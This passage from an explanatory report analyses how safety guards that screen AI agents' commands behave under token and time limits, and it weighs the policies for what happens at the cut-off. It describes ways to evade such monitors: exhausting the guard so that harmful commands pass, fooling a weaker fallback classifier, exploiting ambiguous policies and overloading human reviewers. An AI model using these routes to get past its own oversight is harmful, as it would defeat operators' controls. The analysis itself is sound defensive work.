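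*R* = *e* + Σ ⌈*R*/*T*ⱼ⌉*e*ⱼ.

For example, suppose the program takes 12 seconds, and one urgent program takes 5 seconds and starts every 10 seconds. The urgent program can start twice in 12 seconds, which brings the total to 22 seconds. It can start three times in 22 seconds, which brings the total to 27. It can't start a fourth time within 27 seconds, so *R* is 27 seconds. The calculation assumes that all the programs start together, which is the worst case when execution times are fixed.

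The probabilistic version replaces fixed times with distributions and the strict deadline with a maximum acceptable chance of missing it. Simultaneous starts are then not always the worst case. *Exploring Busy Period for Worst-Case Deadline Failure Probability Analysis* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an urgent program starts every 6 time units and takes 2 or 5 units with equal probability. A second program takes 3 units and must finish within 5. If both start together, the second misses its deadline with probability 0.5. If it starts 4 units later, two runs of the urgent program can delay it, and it misses its deadline with probability 0.75 because it finishes on time only if both runs are short.

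Earlier methods that considered only simultaneous starts could therefore underestimate the risk. Liu, Jiang and colleagues obtain a safe bound by adding up the risk over every point at which a continuous period of urgent work could have begun. In most of their tests, the bound was several orders of magnitude tighter than those from existing methods. But their model differs from a language-model server in several ways:

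| Assumption | Language-model server | What an operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Each program's runs start at least a fixed time apart | Requests can arrive in bursts | Enforce a minimum gap |
| One program runs at a time | Requests share a batch | Use the slowest time in a full batch |
| Interruptions take no time | The server may have to move or recompute a cache | Reserve memory for full-length runs |
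| Execution times are independent | Similar or hostile requests may all run long | Assume that every request reaches its limit |
| A late run stops at its deadline | The server may continue generating | Cancel the request on the server |

As with retries of the same request, wrongly assuming independence can lead to greatly underestimating the risk. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean describe two programs that run one after the other, each taking 10 time units with probability 0.4 and 2 units otherwise. The chance that their total time exceeds 15 units is 0.16 if their times are independent, but 0.4 if they are always long or short together.

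Reusing cached data can also make execution times depend on one another. Many checks begin with the same policy, so a server can save time by processing the policy once and keeping the result. A check then takes longer if that result is no longer in memory. *LLM Query Scheduling with Prefix Reuse and Latency Constraints* shows that scheduling requests to meet first-token deadlines under such reuse is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds the best schedule. The operator can get an upper bound by assuming that nothing is reused.

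Response-time analysis can still work when designers build the server around it. Tsai describes Chronos, a system with a proven response-time test for language models on a single graphics processor. Chronos uses the test to decide which requests to admit, and no admitted request missed its deadline at ten times the normal load. The test's proof relies on a worst-case model of processing time, and the Chronos researchers leave servers with several machines as an open problem.

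### Slack, tardiness and missed deadlines

Gu and colleagues recommend reporting how early or late each result is. If a request has deadline *d* and finishes at time *f*, then

slack = *d* − *f* and tardiness = max(0, *f* − *d*).

If the invented guard returns a verdict after 52 seconds, it has 8 seconds of slack. If it takes 75 seconds, its slack is −15 seconds and its tardiness is 15 seconds. The deadline-miss rate is the fraction of requests with negative slack. The survey prefers to report an attack's effect on this rate as an increase in percentage points rather than as a ratio, because a well-designed system may miss almost no deadlines in normal use. It also suggests reporting the backlog when an attack stops and how long the system takes to recover.

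The operator should count rejected checks as well as late ones. Suppose agents send 1,000 checks, the server rejects 100, and 20 of the other 900 finish late. The miss rate among admitted checks is 2.2%, but 12% of all checks received no verdict in time.

Requests in the same test run aren't independent, because one long queue can delay many of them. In each of Tsai's four test conditions, none of the 720 protected requests was late. Treating them as independent gives an upper bound of 0.53% on the miss rate. But the requests came from only ten runs, and the 95% interval for the chance that a run contains a late request extends to 31%.

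## Choosing what happens when the limit is reached

A check can run out of tokens or time, or the server can be full. In each case, an agent is waiting to run a command and the guard has given no verdict. A limit guarantees that the model stops, but not that it has reached a sound conclusion by then, so the operator has to decide in advance what the software does with the command. Gu and colleagues list this fallback policy among the factors that determine whether extra computation in a model becomes a failure of the whole system.

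If an operator doesn't choose what happens at the limit, the outcome depends on how the software handles an empty reply. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* describes an accidental example. In an early test that asked models to rate the risk of prompts from 0 to 1, with a limit of 16 tokens, 12 of 31 models seemed to rate every prompt at about 1. The reasoning models among them had spent the whole limit on hidden reasoning, and the program that processed the replies had scored each empty one as 1. In a follow-up test on 100 prompts, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no scores at 16 tokens. At 500 tokens, each scored at least 99 of the prompts and separated harmful from harmless ones almost perfectly. If the program had scored empty replies as 0, it would have let every harmful prompt through at the lower limit without an error message.

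### What each policy risks

The main choices are:

- Blocking the command keeps harmful commands out but also stops honest work. Anyone who can make checks run long can use the guard to shut the agent down.
- Allowing the command keeps the agent working. An attacker then only has to keep the guard busy until it reaches the limit.
- Returning a provisional verdict, for example by budget forcing, gives an answer in time. The answer may be wrong, especially if the model has not yet considered the harmful part of the command.
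- Passing the command to a simpler classifier gives a quick answer, but an attacker who can exhaust the guard then only has to fool the weaker model.
- Sending the command to a person may bring better judgement, but people are slow, expensive and easy to overload.

### A cost table for the invented guard

Suppose the invented guard checks a million commands a day with a limit of 5,000 tokens per check, and 100 of the commands are harmful. The limit cuts off 0.12% of the checks on harmless commands, the rate in the earlier test, and 2% of the checks on harmful ones. That leaves about 1,200 harmless commands and two harmful ones without a verdict each day.

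The figures in this example are invented. Blocking a harmless command costs $5 in lost work, and allowing a harmful one costs $500 in damage. Among commands that reach the limit, a provisional verdict wrongly blocks 10% of the harmless ones and allows 20% of the harmful ones, the simpler classifier blocks 5% and allows 40%, and a human reviewer blocks 2% and allows 10%. Each human review costs $4.

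The table gives each policy's daily cost on an ordinary day and under two attacks. In one attack, someone sends 1,000 extra harmful commands designed to reach the limit. In the other, someone hides a puzzle in a popular script, which makes 50,000 extra checks of harmless commands reach the limit.

| Policy | Ordinary day | 1,000 extra harmful commands | 50,000 extra harmless commands |
|---|---|---|---|
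| Block | $6,000 | $6,000 | $256,000 |
| Allow | $1,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |
| Provisional verdict | $800 | $100,800 | $25,800 |
| Simpler classifier | $700 | $200,700 | $13,200 |
| Person | $5,000 | $59,000 | $210,000 |

On an ordinary day, switching to the simpler classifier results in the lowest loss, and allowing everything results in only slightly more. Once an attacker can cause cut-offs at will, allowing results in the highest loss and blocking in the lowest. Allowing becomes worse than blocking when more than 12 harmful commands a day reach the limit, which takes only 11 more than on an ordinary day.

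Blocking, by contrast, adds no harm when an attacker wants to get harmful commands through, but it does the most harm of any policy when the attacker wants to stop people from working. An attacker who knows the policy can choose whichever attack does more damage.

The table also overstates the classifier's benefit, because it assumes that error rates stay the same under attack. If the attacker can find 1,000 harmful commands that the classifier misses, using the classifier costs about $500,000, as much as allowing everything. The table leaves out the compute cost of the long runs and the delays they cause for other checks.

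A single policy for every command is unnecessary. If *b* is the cost of blocking a harmless command and *a* the cost of allowing a harmful one, blocking is cheaper than allowing when the probability that the command is harmful exceeds

*b*/(*a* + *b*).

With the costs above, this threshold is about 1%. Only 0.17% of the commands that reach the limit on an ordinary day are harmful, but under the first attack the share is 46%. For a command the agent can easily undo, a mistake might cost $20, which raises the threshold to 20%. For one that deletes a customer database, a mistake might cost $100,000, which lowers it to 0.005%. The operator could therefore block irreversible commands that reach the limit and use a more lenient policy for the rest. Fixed rules in ordinary software should sort the commands, since a reasoning model doing so could reach its own limit.

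### Why a human queue needs its own limit

If each review takes four minutes, one person can handle 120 cases in an eight-hour shift. The hypothetical guard would need about ten reviewers on an ordinary day and about 430 under the larger attack. With ten reviewers, the smaller attack would add about 1,000 cases to the backlog every day. A four-minute review also exceeds the guard's 60-second deadline, so the command has to stay blocked until a reviewer answers.

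The queue therefore needs a maximum length and a maximum waiting time, with a rule for cases that exceed either. If the rule allows them, an attacker can fill the queue with harmless puzzles and then send the harmful command. Blocking them prevents this, but a full queue then stops legitimate work too.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, if the agent keeps attempting actions that the classifier blocks, the user eventually gets a permission prompt. This gives the agent a chance to find another approach before it interrupts the user.

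People may not catch much more than the classifier does. Anthropic reported that, on every measure, auto mode matched or outperformed developers clicking through permission prompts. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and people who see a few difficult cases may be more careful than people who see many routine ones. But if there were many cut-offs, reviewers would also see many routine cases. If tired reviewers in the example missed half of the harmful commands instead of a tenth, the cost of human review under the first attack would rise from $59,000 to about $259,000.

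### Late jobs in real-time systems

Designers of control software face a similar choice when a job (one run of a repeating program) misses its deadline. They can kill the job and discard its work, or let it finish and skip the next one so that the delay doesn't spread. An engine controller that kills a late fuel calculation can reuse the previous cycle's amount, which will usually be nearly right because the engine's speed changes little in 10 milliseconds.

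A token limit kills a check in much the same way, and the TimeBill tests similarly counted late responses as empty. But the guard can't usefully reuse its last verdict, because the verdict on one command is a poor guide to the next. Skipping the next check would be worse, because a command would then run unchecked.

Anytime algorithms avoid the problem by keeping a usable answer ready at every moment and improving it while time remains. The term comes from work on planning by Dean and Boddy in the 1980s. A route planner, for example, can quickly find some route and replace it only when it finds a shorter one, so running it for longer never gives a worse answer.

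A reasoning model has no such guarantee. It may not state a verdict until the end, and it can abandon a correct conclusion for a wrong one. It might still have the property on average, which is a weaker requirement. Let *A*(*t*) be the share of correct answers when the software stops the reasoning after *t* tokens and prompts the model to answer. The weaker requirement is met if *A*(*t*) never falls as *t* rises.

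### Whether an early answer is usable

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested this weaker property on mathematics and programming problems. They let open models finish their reasoning, cut it at points from 10% to 90% of its length, and made the models answer from what remained. Accuracy generally rose with the amount of reasoning kept, so the models behaved almost like anytime algorithms. One exception was Magistral Small, which did slightly better on programming problems when interrupted late than when allowed to finish.

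On hard problems, models whose reasoning was interrupted early often continued to reason inside their answers, which could become ten times as long as usual. Forcing an immediate answer in a set format usually shortened replies to mathematics problems but lowered accuracy. A guard that can output only "allow", "block" or "review" can't continue reasoning in its verdict, but its accuracy might also fall.

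Warning the model that time is short can be worse than cutting it off. When Wu, Miroyan and colleagues told models to answer faster, some abandoned their reasoning almost immediately and gave wrong answers. On the harder tasks, accuracy fell by up to 30%.

These averages may not apply to the checks that need a provisional verdict, because only unusually long runs reach a guard's limit. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), for example, the smallest budget tested, 256 tokens, was enough to reach at least 95% of the model's accuracy without a limit on two sets of mathematics problems. But on harder competition problems, accuracy did not stabilise at any budget, because some runs never settled on an answer.

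The loss of accuracy under a limit also depends on the model. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six reasoning models under limits from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens and compared the results with those under a limit of 256,000. Tight limits substantially reduced accuracy on mathematics problems, but the size of the drop varied widely between models. Models that usually reasoned briefly tended to lose less, and usual reasoning length predicted the loss better than accuracy without a limit did. An operator choosing a guard should therefore compare candidates under the limit that will apply in operation.

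A limit can improve the answers. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025), a technical report on a model for text and images, tested budgets of 2,000 to 12,000 tokens, plus 500 for the model to finish. On several tasks, the model was more accurate with a budget than when it could write up to 16,384 tokens. NVIDIA suggests that the budgets may have ended repetitive loops and cut short needlessly long reasoning.

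None of these experiments used safety verdicts. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) came closer by calculating, after each token of reasoning, the probability that a model would call an input unsafe if it stopped there. For one harmless message, this probability rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned, so stopping early would have avoided a wrong verdict.

The probability also rose steadily on average across harmless inputs that the models ended up calling unsafe, so the models lack the route planner's guarantee that more time never makes an answer worse. This doesn't show that stopping early is better overall, because the average covers only false alarms, which had to end with a high probability.

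### How much reasoning a safety verdict needs

Ordinary moderation seems to need very little written reasoning. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, NVIDIA researchers trained versions of one 8-billion-parameter model on explanations of different lengths. The table gives each version's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items it catches with the share of flagged items that are actually harmful.

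| Reasoning in the training examples | Standard safety tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| One sentence, about 15 tokens | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Full explanation, about 300 tokens | 0.841 | 0.878 |

On standard tests, one sentence of reasoning worked as well as a full explanation. Longer reasoning helped more with custom policies, which the model had not seen in training. The invented guard checks shell commands against the operator's own policy, so its task is closer to the custom-policy tests than to the standard ones.

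Much of the benefit on standard tests may come from training on explanations rather than from writing them during each check. The researchers also trained a version that could work with or without reasoning. On standard tests, it scored 0.847 with reasoning off and 0.846 with it on. On custom policies, it scored 0.855 with reasoning off and 0.868 with it on. After a cut-off, an operator could run a model like this again with reasoning off instead of running a separate, simpler classifier.

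CoLaGuard, the guard in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, is the closest of these models to an anytime algorithm. It reasons in up to six internal steps and can give a verdict after any of them. Its F1 score rose with each step, from 80.92% with none to 83.78% with six, while the time per check rose only from 236 to 342 milliseconds. A guard that wrote out its reasoning took 4,408 milliseconds. The improvement is an average, so an extra step can still make an individual verdict worse.

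Reasoning can also make a safety classifier less useful when false alarms have to be rare. In tests by Chegini and colleagues, reasoning generally made classifiers more accurate, but one fine-tuned classifier still flagged 15.3% of safe inputs. When they raised the threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of safe inputs, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe inputs with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without. Reasoning had pushed its scores towards 0 or 1 even when it was wrong, so a threshold could no longer separate its mistakes from its correct verdicts.

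Chegini and colleagues found that averaging the scores produced with and without reasoning kept the strengths of both. They tested this only on detecting false statements in model answers, so an operator would have to check that it also works for safety verdicts.

### Reasoning under attack

The best argument for longer reasoning comes from tests with attackers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned while people or programs tried to make them break rules. When the rules were unambiguous, the success rate of most attacks fell towards zero as reasoning increased.

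Forty people were also asked to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. A successful attack took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The average was close to 16 at all three levels in between, so the improvement was uneven. When the testers reused successful attacks at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

Later work by Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar benefits in smaller open models, but robustness fell with more reasoning when attackers could access the reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra compute helped most when a model was already fairly robust. An operator should therefore hide the guard's reasoning from the people whose requests it checks, and shouldn't expect a higher token limit to make a weak guard robust.

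Extra reasoning gave little protection in Zaremba and colleagues' tests when the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker reworded harmful requests until it was unclear whether answering them broke a rule, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of compute. A guard with a vague policy would have the same problem, and clarifying the policy would probably help more than raising the limit.

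The researchers also found that, at every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of runs than in runs of median length. The longest runs seemed to be stuck in unproductive loops. The researchers tested models doing a task rather than guards checking one, and the longest runs may have involved harder inputs. Even so, the finding is a reason to distrust a provisional "allow" from a guard that has reached its limit. The operator could accept a provisional "block" and send a provisional "allow" to a person or another classifier.

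### Guards that hardly reason

Some operators ask the model for its verdict straight away, so there is no reasoning to cut off. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that Uber uses for customer-facing agents. It checks each user request before the agent acts and each reply before the user gets it. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outputs a single token meaning "allow" or "block", and its context is limited to 4,096 tokens. About 93% of the input is a fixed set of instructions, so the server can reuse its stored computation for that part and process only the rest.

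In tests on one processor with loads from 5 to 50 requests a second, the median call took between 19 and 25 milliseconds, and 90% of calls finished within about 57 to 61 milliseconds. The 99th-percentile latency rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds, passing 100 at 30 requests a second. These measurements don't guarantee a maximum time, and they exclude network and application delays.

Even with the reasoning removed, the system still needed a policy at the limit. It rejects overlong inputs before they reach the processor, and these made up 2.1% of production traffic. At a million checks a day, that would be 21,000 rejections, compared with about 1,200 cut-offs for the invented guard. But a rejection takes almost no time, while a check that runs to 5,000 tokens takes 57 seconds.

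The deadline also influenced which model Uber chose. In an earlier comparison, a higher-capacity model let through 7% of a general set of attacks, while the model Uber adopted let through 15%. The higher-capacity model missed the latency target, with a median of 150 milliseconds compared with 95 for the adopted model.

A better policy improved the guard's accuracy without any extra output. The guard was right on 85.7% of test messages with only a general description of each agent, and on 95.9% with a refined list of what each agent was allowed to do. The share of messages it wrongly approved fell from 25.0% to 4.7%. Pal and colleagues report that in production the guard blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and allows fewer than 2% of those it should block.

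These results are good for a one-token guard, but its task was easier than the invented guard's. Uber's guard checks messages between users and agents, not the actions an agent takes in between, and the tests left out attacks spread over several turns. They also didn't include a guard that reasons at length, so they don't show what one would have caught. A command that decodes a hidden script and runs it may look harmless until a model works through what it does.

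Other guards with short outputs are similarly fast. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 29 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3, which outputs about three tokens, and 57 milliseconds for its own guard, which reasons internally. These times are comparable only within one set of tests, since CoLaGuard took about 59 milliseconds in *RealGuard*'s tests and 342 in its own paper.

The hypothetical guard could output a one-token verdict about 10 milliseconds after the 0.4-second prefill, and the software could save that verdict before longer reasoning starts. As with an anytime algorithm, a usable answer would then be available from the first half-second even if the reasoning were cut short, although later reasoning might still make the answer worse.

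In Anthropic's two-stage classifier, the reasoning stage handles only actions that the quick filter has flagged. An operator who falls back on the filter's verdict when reasoning is cut off will therefore always block the action, so an attacker can't get a flagged command approved by prolonging the reasoning. The attacker can still disrupt legitimate work, and a harmful command that the filter fails to flag runs without any reasoning.
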